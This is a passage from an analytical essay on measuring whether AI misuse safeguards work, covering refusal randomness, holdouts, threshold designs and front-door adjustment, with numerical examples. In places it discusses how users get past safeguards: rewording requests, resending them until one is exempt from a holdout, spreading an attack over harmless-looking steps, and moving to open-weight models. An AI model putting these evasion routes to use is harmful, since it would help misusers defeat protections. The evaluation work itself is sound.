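where Y is 1 if the user continues. The average contribution is the estimated effect on the conversations that the model refused. Refused conversations enter as the gap between what the user did and what the user would probably have done after an answer. Answered conversations correct errors in that prediction, with more weight on requests that resemble refused ones. In large samples, the estimate is right if either model is.

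Kireyev traces two copies of the hypnosis prompt through this formula. In the refused copy, the user stopped, although the predicted chance of continuing after an answer was 29.3%. The model had refused 16.32% of the requests in that cell, so the contribution is −0.293 / 0.1632 ≈ −1.80. In the answered copy, the user also stopped, despite a 37.1% predicted chance of continuing. This copy contributes +2.24, because the user's stopping suggests the predictions were too high. The average over all 36,410 conversations is −0.134, a drop of 13.4 percentage points.

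The estimator still assumes that the embedding and moderation score capture everything that affects both refusal and continuing. This is very plausible for identical prompts but less so for similar ones, since the model may react to a jailbreak phrase that the embedding misses. To test how strong such a hidden cause would have to be, Kireyev lets the odds of refusal differ within a matched pair by a factor of Γ and raises Γ until the result could be due to chance. In six of the cells with precise estimates, Γ had to exceed 3 under at least one version of matching. That is fairly reassuring, although a phrase that models have learned to refuse could easily triple the odds.

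### What refusals did to continued use

Thirteen of the 19 cells had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, refusals significantly reduced the chance that the user continued, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The table lists these seven and two of the six cells with no clear effect.

| Model and conversations | Effect of a refusal (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023), WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
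| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023), WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b, LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024), WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o, WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b, LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o, WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| Koala-13b, LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

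Adjustment greatly changed some estimates. Koala-13b's users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after another response, but the gap shrank to 3 points after adjustment. People who send risky requests often leave early whatever the model does, so the raw comparison overstates the effect of refusals. Some of the smaller effects also depend on which classifier labels the refusals. When Kireyev used a different one, the effect for Vicuna-13b was no longer significant.

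GPT-3.5 Turbo had the only sizeable positive estimate. After its refusals, 78% of non-empty follow-up messages retried or escalated the refused request. Kireyev attributes the result to persistent users, but the share was also 78% across all 13 cells, so it can't explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo differs. Empty messages are a better explanation, because they made up 41% of follow-ups in this cell and at most 5.5% in any other, and they often led the model to produce what it had just refused. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, the estimate fell to +1.9 points.

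The 78% may be the study's most useful figure for judging a safeguard, since it means that users who continue after a refusal are usually trying again to get the same thing. Users who stop haven't necessarily given up, because the study counts messages only within one conversation. In the three largest cells of risky WildChat conversations, roughly four in five matched pairs came from the same internet address. Some of these users may have abandoned a refused conversation and pasted the same prompt into a new one. To measure misuse, a developer would have to follow the account and measure harm instead of continued use.

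The method also works worst for the strictest models. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky requests, and for nearly half of them the predicted chance of refusal was above 90%. This left so few comparable answers that the interval around the estimated effect was 23 points wide. Kireyev excluded the model from the main results.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found a similar limit by sending 876 harmful prompts to four small open models. Depending on the model, between 13% and 24% of prompts got different decisions across five attempts at a commonly used randomness setting. Decisions were more stable for prompts with words such as "bomb". In one breakdown by topic, decisions were unstable for 89% of requests for copyrighted material but for none of the 15 prompts about self-harm. Natural randomness is therefore most informative about borderline requests and may provide almost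 no information about the most dangerous ones.

Kireyev's logs run from April 2023 to July 2025, and the newest model in them is GPT-4.1 mini. Current products also use separate classifiers. A classifier that scores only the user's text will normally give the same text the same score every time, so its blocking decisions don't have this kind of randomness. If a classifier scores the response, its decisions vary somewhat because the response varies.

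A developer that saves complete prompts can do better than matching. As *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* points out, an analyst can send the saved text to the model again and count how often each kind of response comes back. If the model refuses 30 of 50 times, the probability of refusal for that exact text is about 60%, and the analyst doesn't need an embedding to approximate the text. The developer must rerun the same version of the model with the same settings. The analyst could then use the result in a direct comparison or to supply the variation in withholding that front-door adjustment needs.

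### Randomized holdouts

In a randomized holdout, the developer switches a safeguard off for a small random share of the traffic it would normally cover. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Manapat proposed a similar approach for fraud detection at Stripe, a payments company. Once Stripe's models blocked a payment, nobody could observe whether the cardholder would have disputed it. Adding a small amount of randomness to the live system would let the company see what happens to payments it would otherwise block.

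Suppose a classifier would block 200,000 requests in a month, each from a different user, and the developer randomly lets 1% through. Misuse follows 3% of the 2,000 answered requests and 1% of the 198,000 blocked ones. Blocking therefore reduces misuse by an estimated 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1.3 to 2.7, and prevents roughly 4,000 cases. This calculation needs no model of intent and no mediator.

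The calculation requires the developer to measure misuse the same way in both groups. If the developer counts harmful text in the model's responses, blocked requests will have a low rate by definition. The calculation also assumes that exempting one user doesn't change what others do. Choosing requests at random would quickly break this assumption, because an attacker could resend a blocked request until one is exempt. If 1% of requests are exempt, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one exemption. Assigning whole accounts, or groups of linked accounts, is safer.

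Published moderation trials show that such tests can need a lot of traffic. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* reports two trials on Nextdoor. The first reduced views of offensive comments by only 12%, because the filter acted only after someone had reported a comment. The second scored posts as soon as users created them and cut views of offensive posts by 95%. Neither trial found a significant effect on how much offensive content people wrote, but this is weak evidence of no effect because few users wrote any. The published means and standard deviations imply a margin of error of about a third of the average number of offensive comments, so a 20% reduction could easily have gone unnoticed in either trial, despite their 100,000 users.

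*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) reports a trial on Reddit in which people who had posted toxic comments talked with a chatbot about their behaviour. The control group had also agreed to take part but had no conversation. None of the six outcomes differed significantly between the groups, including the share of toxic comments and whether moderators later removed any comments. Researchers can ask for consent in a study like this, but doing so would work badly for a misuse safeguard because attackers would be among the people most eager to join a group without the safeguard.

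### Randomly timed rollouts

A developer that can't permanently withhold a new safeguard from any account can still randomize when each account gets it. It might divide accounts into ten groups, put the groups in random order, and turn on the safeguard for one more group each week. Until the last group gets it, the developer can compare groups that have the safeguard with groups that don't.

*Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (2021) analyses data of this kind, including data from a police training programme that randomly assigned officers' start dates. Researchers often analyse such data with difference-in-differences, the correction that Glynn and Kashin used. If the timing is random, they can instead treat earlier outcomes as covariates and choose how much weight to give them, which can make the estimates considerably more precise.

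The timing of ordinary rollouts is rarely random. *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games* (2025) describes how Activision introduced automated voice-chat moderation in its *Call of Duty* games. The moderation began in North America in August 2023 and expanded to most of the world on November 10, the day a new game in the series came out. Comparing behaviour before and after November 10 would mix the effect of moderation with the effects of the new game and its players. An AI developer has the same problem when it launches a safeguard together with a new model, or releases one quickly after an attack.

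Even a properly randomized rollout measures only short-term effects. Attackers may need several weeks to find a way around the safeguard, and by then every group will have it. They may also move to accounts that don't have the safeguard yet, which would make it look more effective than it is.

### Comparing scores just above and below a threshold

Many safeguards act when a classifier's score passes a fixed threshold. Such a rule leaves a front-door analysis without overlap, but researchers can instead use a regression discontinuity design, which compares requests just above and just below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.90, requests that score 0.899 and 0.901 probably come from users with similar intentions, yet the system blocks only those that score 0.901. A sudden change in misuse at the threshold is then an effect of the block.

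Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, applied it to 412 million Facebook comments by US users. A classifier scored comments for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments above one threshold and deleted those above a higher one. For each user, the researchers took the first comment that scored close to a threshold and looked at what the user did afterwards.

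Crossing a threshold did not completely determine what happened, because user reports and other systems also led to deletions or prevented them. The researchers therefore divided the jump in the outcome by the jump in the probability of deletion:

effect of deletion = (change in later violations at the threshold) / (change in probability of deletion at the threshold)

For example, if crossing the threshold made deletion 50 percentage points more likely and reduced later violations by 0.06 per user, a deletion would reduce later violations by 0.12 per user. This estimate applies to comments that Facebook deleted only because their score crossed the threshold.

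Deletion reduced violations by about 0.12 per first-time offender over the following week, roughly half the average of 0.23 among users just below the threshold. The first-time offenders whose comments were deleted also commented less at first. After four weeks, the drop in commenting was no longer clear, but the drop in violations remained. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deletion also reduced violations by other participants. Hiding a comment had no significant effect on anyone. One plausible reason is that Facebook warned people when it deleted their comments but not when it hid them.

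The design assumes that users just above and just below the threshold are alike and that nothing else changes at the threshold. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested this by repeating the analysis on users' behaviour before the comment and found no differences. They also found no bunching of scores just below the threshold, which would have suggested that users were rewording comments to avoid deletion. AI users have much more opportunity to reword their requests, because they see at once whether a request went through and can try again. If they do, the group just below the threshold would contain the most persistent people. Using only the first request from each account would help, unless attackers practise on other accounts.

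The Facebook study also used the moderation system to measure violations, so users who learned to word threats in ways the classifier missed would appear to have improved. A developer that uses one classifier both to block requests and to count misuse would have the same problem.

Threshold comparisons can also show what a flag does when people make the final decision. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) studied a tool that marks possibly damaging edits on 23 language editions of Wikipedia. Editors undid fewer than 6% of edits just below the "maybe damaging" threshold and about 17% just above it. The flag multiplied the odds of reversal by about 3.4 at this threshold but by only 1.5 at the "very likely damaging" one. An effect at one threshold may therefore be a poor guide to the effect at another, and it is little evidence of the effect on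 requests far above either.

### Answering dangerous requests for the sake of a test

The obvious objection to a holdout is that it lets through requests the developer has reason to think are dangerous. The hypothetical holdout of 2,000 requests would lead to about 40 additional cases of misuse. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues raise this objection to experiments on moderation and add that malicious users could exploit the random gaps. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), a study of a Reddit community, also rejects random changes to which comments moderators delete, for practical and ethical reasons.

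Users' consent doesn't answer the objection. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), a social media platform relied on users' acceptance of its terms and conditions to experiment on 1% of them without telling them, so that knowing about the study wouldn't change their behaviour. But when someone uses an AI model to defraud or attack another person, the victim may never have accepted any terms. According to *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks* (2017), the principles for online experiments include beneficence, justice and respect for the public interest as well as respect for the participants, and experiments on millions of people can do correspondingly more harm.

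Developers could restrict holdouts to less serious misuse, such as spam, because a holdout large enough to measure a safeguard's effect allows about as many extra cases when misuse is rare as when it is common. In the earlier examples of a safeguard that halves misuse, each group needed about 47,000 accounts when the unprotected rate was one in a thousand, and 470 million when it was one in ten million. In both examples, the unprotected group would produce about 24 more cases than it would have with the safeguard. Comparing a small holdout with a very large protected group lowers that number to about 16. Sixteen extra spam campaigns might be acceptable in order to learn whether a safeguard works, but sixteen extra attempts to make a biological weapon would not be.

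A developer could also randomize only borderline requests. *Multivariate Tie-breaker Designs* (2022) defines a tie-breaker design as one that always treats subjects above an upper cutoff, never treats those below a lower one, and randomizes between them. For example, a developer could block every request scoring above 0.95, allow every request scoring below 0.85, and toss a coin for the rest. Widening the middle range provides more information but lets through more requests that the developer would rather block. With no middle range, the design becomes an ordinary threshold design. Kluger and Owen (2021), in *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs*, proved that a threshold design needs about 2.8 times more subjects than a tie-breaker design to estimate the effect at a single score equally well.

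This reply is convincing for requests in the middle range, but developers care most about requests that score above it. If most requests near the threshold are harmless, as they may be with classifiers as cautious as Anthropic's, answering some of them does little harm, but blocking them also prevents little misuse. A small effect there would not show that the safeguard fails against determined attackers, who might write requests that score much higher or disguise them so well that they score close to zero.

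Experiments that add protection are the easiest to defend. A developer can test a new safeguard against the existing one, as Nextdoor did with its filters, so that nobody becomes less safe than before. If the new safeguard works, waiting for results delays its benefits, but a developer that would have introduced it gradually anyway loses nothing by randomizing the order. Threshold comparisons and chance refusals require no additional dangerous answers. TeBlunthuis and colleagues similarly note that threshold studies don't subject users to an intervention without their consent.

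Refusing to test can also harm users, because the safeguard may be blocking legitimate work without reducing misuse. Kireyev warns that a company could misuse test results by citing estimates of lost engagement to justify refusing fewer harmful requests. A developer that measures only whether users stay would count the users lost to its safeguard but miss any misuse it prevented.

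## Which logged events can stand for the mediator and for misuse

A developer that rules out holdouts and has no usable threshold may turn to front-door adjustment. It must choose one logged event as the mediator, M, and another as the measure of misuse, Y. The safeguard has to change M, because an event that would be the same without the safeguard can't carry any of its effect. M also has to vary in both groups, or overlap fails.

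The table applies these two tests to a hypothetical safeguard that withholds responses to flagged requests on some traffic and only scores the rest.

| Candidate for M | Does the safeguard change it? | Does it vary in both groups? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier score | No, if users write the same text either way | Yes |
| Flag | No, for the same reason | Yes |
| Withheld response | Yes | Only if the model sometimes refuses by itself |
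| Account action | Yes, if flags or blocks lead to it | Usually, because developers also act on other evidence |
| All of these together | In part | Rarely for every combination |

### Scores and flags describe the request

Silent scoring means running a classifier on traffic without acting on the result. Anthropic's self-assessment already works much like this. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that it runs in the background where users can't see it. Every night it groups the flags by organization, and accounts with several serious flags in one day go to the safety team.

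Suppose the classifier scores every request, but enforcement applies only to exposed requests. The classifier flags a request if the score of its text, g(W), is above a threshold c. If the user would write the same text W with or without exposure, the flag would also be the same, F(1) = F(0). Enforcement changes only what happens after the flag, so the flag describes the request but does not mediate the safeguard's effect on misuse.

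Using it as M anyway can give badly wrong estimates. In the invented population from before, the exposed group has 4,000 harmful users and 1,000 others, and the unexposed group has 1,000 harmful users and 4,000 others. This time, the classifier flags 90% of harmful users' requests and 10% of the others'. The system withholds every flagged response in the exposed group and none in the unexposed group. As before, harmful users commit misuse in 50% of cases after an answer and 10% after a withheld response, while the others do so in 10% and 2% of cases, respectively.

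| Exposure | Flag | Requests | Cases of misuse | Misuse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | Flagged | 3,700 | 362 | 9.8% |
| Exposed | Not flagged | 1,300 | 290 | 22.3% |
| Unexposed | Flagged | 1,300 | 490 | 37.7% |
| Unexposed | Not flagged | 3,700 | 410 | 11.1% |

The classifier flags 74% of exposed requests and 26% of unexposed ones, only because different people sent them. The front-door formula treats this 48-point gap as an effect of the safeguard. Averaged over the two exposure levels, the misuse rate is 23.7% for flagged requests and 16.7% for the rest. The formula therefore estimates that the safeguard increases misuse by 0.48 × 7.0 ≈ 3.4 points. In fact, the safeguard would cut misuse from 30% to 11.6% if it covered everyone. If the two groups had contained the same mix of users, the formula would have given zero, which is also wrong.

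The safeguard can change the flag by changing what users write. Someone who expects a block may disguise a request, though this is less likely for an account's first request than for its tenth. A classifier that scores responses can also give a lower score when a refusal replaces the harmful answer. The developer can prevent this by saving the original response's score.

Gaps in the log can make it look as if the safeguard causes flags. When Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for contractors, the system did not log flags either. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access without these filters over eleven months. If an analyst combined their chats with ordinary traffic, flags would appear only where the filters ran. Rescoring the saved text would fill the gap if the developer used the same version of the classifier throughout.

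A silent flag is more useful as a covariate. It is fixed before the safeguard acts, so the analyst can include it in X to help compare requests that looked equally harmful. But overlap then requires that the system sometimes answer flagged requests in the exposed group, for example because of an outage.

### Withheld responses and account actions

A withheld response is a better candidate for the mediator because the safeguard causes it and the user experiences it. Medical researchers similarly distinguish being assigned a treatment from taking it. *Conditional Front-door Adjustment for Heterogeneous Treatment Assignment Effect Estimation Under Non-adherence* (2025) uses treatment intake as the mediator and assumes that assignment affects the outcome only through intake. In our setting, safeguard exposure corresponds to assignment and the withheld response corresponds to intake.

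A log can record the flag and the withheld response separately. For example, the self-assessment that Zhang and colleagues describe records whether Claude refused separately from whether the request seemed harmful. The developer also needs to decide which response M refers to. If M is the response to an account's first request, a user who is refused, rewords the request and gets an answer still has M = 1, and any resulting misuse counts in Y. If M meant that every attempt failed, it would depend on how hard the user tried.

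Developers also act on whole accounts. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) lists warnings and throttled, limited, suspended or terminated access, and treats real-time blocks separately. Newsroom America reports that, alongside ChatGPT's new warnings about child abuse material, OpenAI removes the flagged conversation, and that repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions, account closure or reports to the authorities.

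Many of these actions come too late to serve as M. If someone misuses a model on Monday and loses access on Wednesday, the misuse caused the ban. An analyst who counts both over the same week will see them occur together and may conclude that bans increase misuse. Counting account actions in the first week and misuse from the second week onwards avoids this mistake. But a person can't misuse the model through a closed account, so the outcome then has to include misuse from their other accounts.

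Account actions also tend to come after several flags have accumulated. Whether an account receives such an action depends on how heavily its owner uses the service and on what happened to earlier requests. The analyst would probably need the repeated-exposure method of Breum and colleagues, which has stricter overlap requirements.

Putting several events into M makes it easier to argue that M carries the safeguard's whole effect, including any effect of bans. But overlap must then hold for every combination of events, and it fails in cases such as when only the safeguard can show a warning. The silent flag and score should still stay out of M, because including them would again make a difference between users look like an effect.

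### When nothing is withheld without the safeguard

To estimate the average treatment effect (ATE), the front-door formula needs E[Y | M = 1, A = 0], the misuse rate among unexposed requests whose responses the system withheld. If the system answers every unexposed request, the log contains no such requests, so even an infinitely large log would not identify the ATE. Jung and colleagues rule this case out by requiring both the exposed and unexposed groups to contain every mediator value that the formula uses.

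A variation on the original constructed log shows how much can depend on the missing number. The exposed group is unchanged: the system withholds 60% of responses, and misuse follows 42% of answers and 8.4% of withheld responses. In the unexposed group, the system now answers everything, so misuse follows 18% of requests. With no safeguard, the misuse rate would be 0.5 × 42% + 0.5 × 18% = 30%. With the safeguard on every request, it would be 14.5% if the unexposed group's missing misuse rate after withheld responses were 0%, and 44.5% if it were 100%. The ATE could therefore be anything from a fall of 15.5 points to a rise of 14.5.

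The effect on the exposed (ATT) is still identified. To find it, the analyst needs E[Y(0) | A = 1], the misuse rate that exposed requests would have had without the safeguard. Let Y(m = 0) be the outcome if the user gets an answer. The derivation has three steps:

1. Without the safeguard, every exposed request would have been answered. By complete mediation, E[Y(0) | A = 1] = E[Y(m = 0) | A = 1].
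2. Because the mediator is unconfounded, exposed requests that got an answer have the same average Y(m = 0) as all exposed requests. This gives E[Y(m = 0) | A = 1] = E[Y(m = 0) | A = 1, M = 0].
3. Requests with M = 0 did get an answer, so by consistency their average Y(m = 0) is the misuse rate in the log, E[Y | A = 1, M = 0].

Subtracting this from the observed misuse rate gives

ATT = E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 1, M = 0]

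This compares all safeguarded traffic with the part that the safeguard let through. In the example, it is 21.84% − 42% = −20.16 points, which is the true value. Glynn and Kashin also write the result as a product:

ATT = P(M = 1 | A = 1) · { E[Y | A = 1, M = 1] − E[Y | A = 1, M = 0] }

In this example, the formula gives 0.6 × (8.4% − 42%), or −20.16 percentage points, as before. With covariates, the analyst makes the comparison among similar requests and averages the results over the exposed group. Guo and colleagues require both mediator values to occur in both groups even for the ATT, but this formula doesn't use the empty cell.

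As in the job-training study, the formula uses no outcomes from the unexposed group. Glynn and Kashin (2018) see this as useful for designing studies of treatments that researchers can't withhold from anyone. The formula would let a developer estimate the effect of a safeguard that covers all traffic, such as Anthropic's classifiers on Fable 5, although estimates from logs normally need some traffic without the safeguard. The developer would have to know from the system's design that every request would get an answer without the safeguard.

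The estimate is valid only if the requests let through resemble the ones stopped, which is doubtful when a classifier selects requests by their content.

If the model itself refuses some unexposed requests, those refusals can restore overlap, which lets the analyst estimate the ATE. The shortcut for the ATT no longer works, because some exposed requests would have been refused anyway, so the analyst has to use the full formula with the unexposed group's refusal rate.

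A handful of refusals is too few for a precise estimate. If the model refused only 10 of the 5,000 unexposed requests in the example, the uncertainty in the misuse rate for those 10 would alone give the ATE a standard error of about 1.8 points, compared with 0.37 in the original log. The consistency assumption also requires that refusals affect users in the same way as blocks.

### Choosing an outcome that withholding does not determine

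Developers could define misuse as a harmful answer to the logged request. Withholding the response then prevents misuse by definition, and E[Y | A = 1, M = 1] is zero. If the system withholds 60% of responses and 5% of the answers it lets through are harmful, then under the reduced formula misuse falls by 0.6 × 5 = 3 percentage points, regardless of what users do next.

A causal study needs an outcome that can still happen after the safeguard withholds a response. The developer could use a later outcome, such as whether the account gets a harmful answer to any other request in the next seven days, or a wider one, such as whether anyone used the model's output in an attack. Wider outcomes are closer to the harm the safeguard is meant to prevent, but a developer will rarely learn about them.

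Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, recommend scoring the user's request separately from the model's response. Their advice is for testers, but it would also suit logs. The request scores over the following week would show whether blocked users kept trying, and the response scores would show whether they succeeded. A safeguard might reduce successes without reducing attempts. They also advise agreeing on what counts as a violation before testing starts. In a study of logs, that would stop an analyst from choosing the definition that makes the safeguard look best.

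Safeguards affect which cases of misuse investigators find, so counts of confirmed cases can be biased even though they seem more trustworthy than classifier labels. If a flag leads a reviewer to an account, exposed accounts will have more confirmed misuse than unexposed accounts that behave the same way.

### When the filter and the outcome label share errors

A classifier that labels outcomes can make the same mistakes as the filter. Suppose users send 1,000 harmful requests, of which a filter stops 800 and the other 200 get harmful answers. A separate classifier, which labels the outcomes afterwards, recognizes all 800 of the stopped requests as harmful but misses 160 of the 200 that were answered, because the same disguises get past both.

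| | Actual harmful answers | Harmful answers in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 1,000 | 840 |
| With the filter | 200 | 40 |
| Reduction | 80% | 95% |

The log overstates the percentage reduction because the outcome classifier misses a much larger share of the misuse that remains than of the misuse the filter stopped. The log correctly shows that the filter prevented 800 cases, but the developer would think that 40 remained when there were 200. If the filter itself labelled the outcomes, the log would show none remaining.

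An outcome classifier that is worse overall could still give the right percentage reduction, so independence from the filter matters more here than recall. For example, if the classifier caught a random 20% of harmful answers, it would flag 200 without the filter and 40 with it, a reduction of 80%.

In the reduced formula for the ATT, shared errors can instead hide a benefit. The formula uses answered requests in the exposed group to estimate misuse without the safeguard. Any harmful requests among these are ones the filter missed, so the outcome classifier misses most of the harm too. The estimate is then too low, and the safeguard seems to have prevented less misuse than it did.

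If related models measure both the mediator and misuse, they are likely to share errors. Claude assesses its own conversations for misuse, and Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes how the company uses its models to grade Claude's responses in safety evaluations, with human review as an additional check. 凤凰网 reports that Claude learned self-assessment from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and would share any of that model's blind spots.

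Using self-assessment to measure outcomes would cause another problem if different models served the two groups. 凤凰网 reports that in tests on four sizes of model, recall rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest at the same 1% false-positive rate. If a large model served the exposed group and a small one served the unexposed group, and each group had 100 real cases, the models could detect 96 in the exposed group and 16 in the unexposed group. A developer should use one classifier to label all the outcomes, preferably one unrelated to the filter.

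Even an unrelated classifier may not make independent errors. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tested three openly available safety classifiers on 13 public datasets and found that they missed 46% to 59% of harmful items on average. They then gave GPT-5.4 ten labelled examples and asked it to judge whether each classifier's decision was correct. It found 57% to 73% of the wrong decisions, depending on the classifier and the instructions, but several evaluators missed some of the same ones.

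### Human audits of random samples

Human reviewers can reveal shared errors if they read a random sample that includes unflagged conversations. They should not know whether the safeguard covered a conversation, since that could influence their judgement. The developer can sample some kinds of conversation more heavily than others and correct for this with weights. If reviewers read conversation i with probability sᵢ, the estimated misuse rate among N conversations is

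(1/N) · Σ Yᵢ / sᵢ

where the sum covers the conversations they read. A case that had a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten.

When misuse is rare, reviewers have to read many answers to find it. Suppose the 160 harmful answers that both classifiers missed are among a million unflagged ones. Reviewers would have to read about 190,000 at random to find 30 of them. If 100 of the 160 were among the 20,000 answers with the highest scores below the threshold, reviewers would find about ten by reading 2,000 of those at random. The other 60 would still be hard to find among the remaining 980,000, and they might come from the most careful attackers.

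Privacy rules keep auditors from reading some traffic. Faulkner and colleagues describe services where no person may read users' inputs, and stricter ones where even models may not process the readable text. Anthropic's new monitoring for enterprise customers analyzes conversations stored in the customers' own cloud. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can review them. The customers' security teams receive case files without prompts or responses, which they could check against their own stored data. Unless customers do these checks and share the results, an audited misuse rate describes only the traffic the developer can read.

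Audits do not reveal a user's intent. According to Oathout and colleagues, most people who ask an AI model for security help are defenders, and the same tool can protect a network or break into one. Reviewers can more reliably judge whether an answer contains a working exploit than whether the user will attack anyone with it.

### Misuse spread over many requests

Some misuse can't be seen in any single request. Pogorelec cites an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Each step of such an attack may look harmless. If an attack took 40 harmless-looking requests, a study that labelled each request separately would record 40 harmless outcomes.

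The developer can instead study accounts or groups of linked accounts over a period such as a month. Y would then record whether monitoring across requests found a pattern of attack, and M could be the number of withheld responses. A user whose third request fails may change the next 37 requests, so a single yes-or-no mediator would miss much of what happened. Breum and colleagues' method can handle such a sequence where there is enough overlap.

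The choice of unit can also change the answer when misuse is concentrated. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic traced more than 100,000 serious child-abuse violations to one API customer. Stopping that customer would be a large reduction in misuse if we count requests, but a reduction of only one if we count customers. Neither count shows how many people were involved, because an API customer may serve thousands of end users or be a single person running a script.

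### Misuse that leaves the log

A blocked user can continue on another account or with another company's model. Suppose a safeguard stops 200 people who would otherwise have obtained attack code. Fifty give up, 80 get the code through a different account, and 70 get it from a model they run on their own computers. If we count misuse only on the original accounts, the safeguard appears to prevent 200 cases. Linking accounts would lower that to 120, and a complete record of misuse across all accounts and models would lower it to 50. Front-door adjustment can't correct this error, because Y is recorded incorrectly for the people who moved.

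Displaced attackers can switch to other models. Oathout and colleagues report that the leading open-weight model, which anyone can download, produced a violation on 44% of 1,849 cyber misuse prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two were under 1%. It is therefore hard to assume that a user who disappears from the log has stopped. The 44% figure is not the share of displaced attackers who would succeed, since they can rephrase their requests and some tasks need a stronger model.

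Developers can recover some of the missing outcomes by sharing information. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* argues that stopping online predators requires coordination between organizations. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has begun to take part in Lantern, the Tech Coalition's programme for exchanging signals about child sexual exploitation across platforms. Such signals could show a developer that someone it had blocked was active elsewhere. They would not cover a model running on a private computer, because nobody receives reports of its use. A developer without outside data can still estimate the effect on misuse of its own service, but that effect may be much larger than the effect on the number of victims.

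## Does the safeguard work only through the logged event

If the mediator, M, is a withheld response, complete mediation requires that a user who gets an answer would behave the same way afterwards whether or not the extra check was running. This is a strong assumption because safeguards usually come with published policies, bans, identity checks and changes to the model, and users may react to any of these.

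### Paths that bypass a withheld response

The table gives four such paths. The signs are judgements about how each path probably works, not measurements.

| Path | Likely effect on misuse | Front-door estimate of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Users know about the safeguard and don't try | Lowers it | Too small |
| Bans and identity checks stop users whose requests were not withheld | Lowers it on this service | Too small |
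| The model gives less risky detail in the answers it does provide | Usually lowers it | Too small |
| Users change their requests because they expect a block | Uncertain | Too small or too large |

Deterrence violates complete mediation only if exposed users know more about the safeguard than unexposed ones. If a developer tells everyone about a check that covers only some accounts, the announcement may discourage attackers in both groups. Even a perfect estimate of the average effect (ATE) would then miss this benefit, because the ATE compares exposure levels.

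If an account is banned because the system withheld several of its responses, the ban is a consequence of M and the formula includes its effect. A ban that follows a flag on a request the system answered bypasses M, as does an identity check that a user must complete before sending anything.

Altered requests are the hardest to judge. Most users who continue after a refusal try again, but those retries result from the withheld response. The path that bypasses the logged event consists of changes users make before any block. A vaguer request may get a less useful answer, which lowers misuse, but a user who has already made the effort to disguise a request may also decide to ask for more.

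### How a detector can change behaviour in the wrong direction

Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, analyse this kind of reaction mathematically. Their model concerns the detection of AI-written text, not misuse. A writer decides what share of a task to give to a language model, and the result is a blend of the writer's text and the model's. The detector looks at one attribute of the text, such as how often it uses words typical of AI, and flags the text if that attribute is above a threshold. The writer can edit the text to lower the attribute. Each writer makes the choices that maximize

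quality − penalty if flagged − cost of writing by hand − cost of editing

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that a detector can lead some writers to use language models more, even if the penalty is extremely severe.

An invented example shows why. Each cliché lowers the value of a text by 1 point. The writer's own draft has two clichés and the model's has four, but the model's draft saves effort and has better arguments, which together are worth 1.5 points. Removing two clichés takes effort worth 3 points and removing four takes effort worth 4.2, so nobody would remove them without a detector. The detector flags any text that contains a cliché.

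| | Own draft | Model's draft |
|---|---|---|
| No detector, no editing | −2 | −4 + 1.5 = −2.5 |
| Detector, all clichés removed | −3 | −4.2 + 1.5 = −2.7 |

The writer does better with their own draft when there is no detector. The detector makes both drafts need editing, and the model's needs only 1.2 points more effort, so the writer switches to the model. Any penalty above 0.7 points causes this switch, and a larger one has no further effect because the writer avoids it.

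Jagadeesan and colleagues also show that a detector, even one that penalizes a real fault, can make some people's writing worse by discouraging them from using a model that argues better than they do. The detected attribute never increases. They also found that many more style words rose and then fell in frequency in computer science abstracts between 2022 and 2025 than in earlier three-year periods. Detection may have caused this, but newer language models may also use those words less.

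If users respond to safeguards in a similar way, classifier scores would fall after a developer introduces a safeguard, whether or not misuse fell. Some users might also ask for more harmful help than before, because they have to disguise their requests anyway. Exposure would then increase misuse among users who get answers, and front-door adjustment would overstate the safeguard's benefit.

The theorems prove that such writers can exist but not that they are common. They also assume that people know exactly where the threshold is, which few attackers would. In the model, detection never increases AI use if nobody can evade the detector by editing, so altered requests are less of a worry when the safeguard's classifier is hard to fool.

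### Why the estimate leaves out deterrence

Return to the constructed log in which the safeguard reduced misuse by 9.6 percentage points. Suppose that exposure also deters some users, which lowers misuse by a further 2 points whether or not the system withholds the response. The true effect is now a fall of 11.6 points. In the log, only the two misuse rates for exposed requests change:

| Exposure | Response | Misuse rate before | Misuse rate with deterrence |
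|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | Answered | 42% | 40% |
| Exposed | Withheld | 8.4% | 6.4% |
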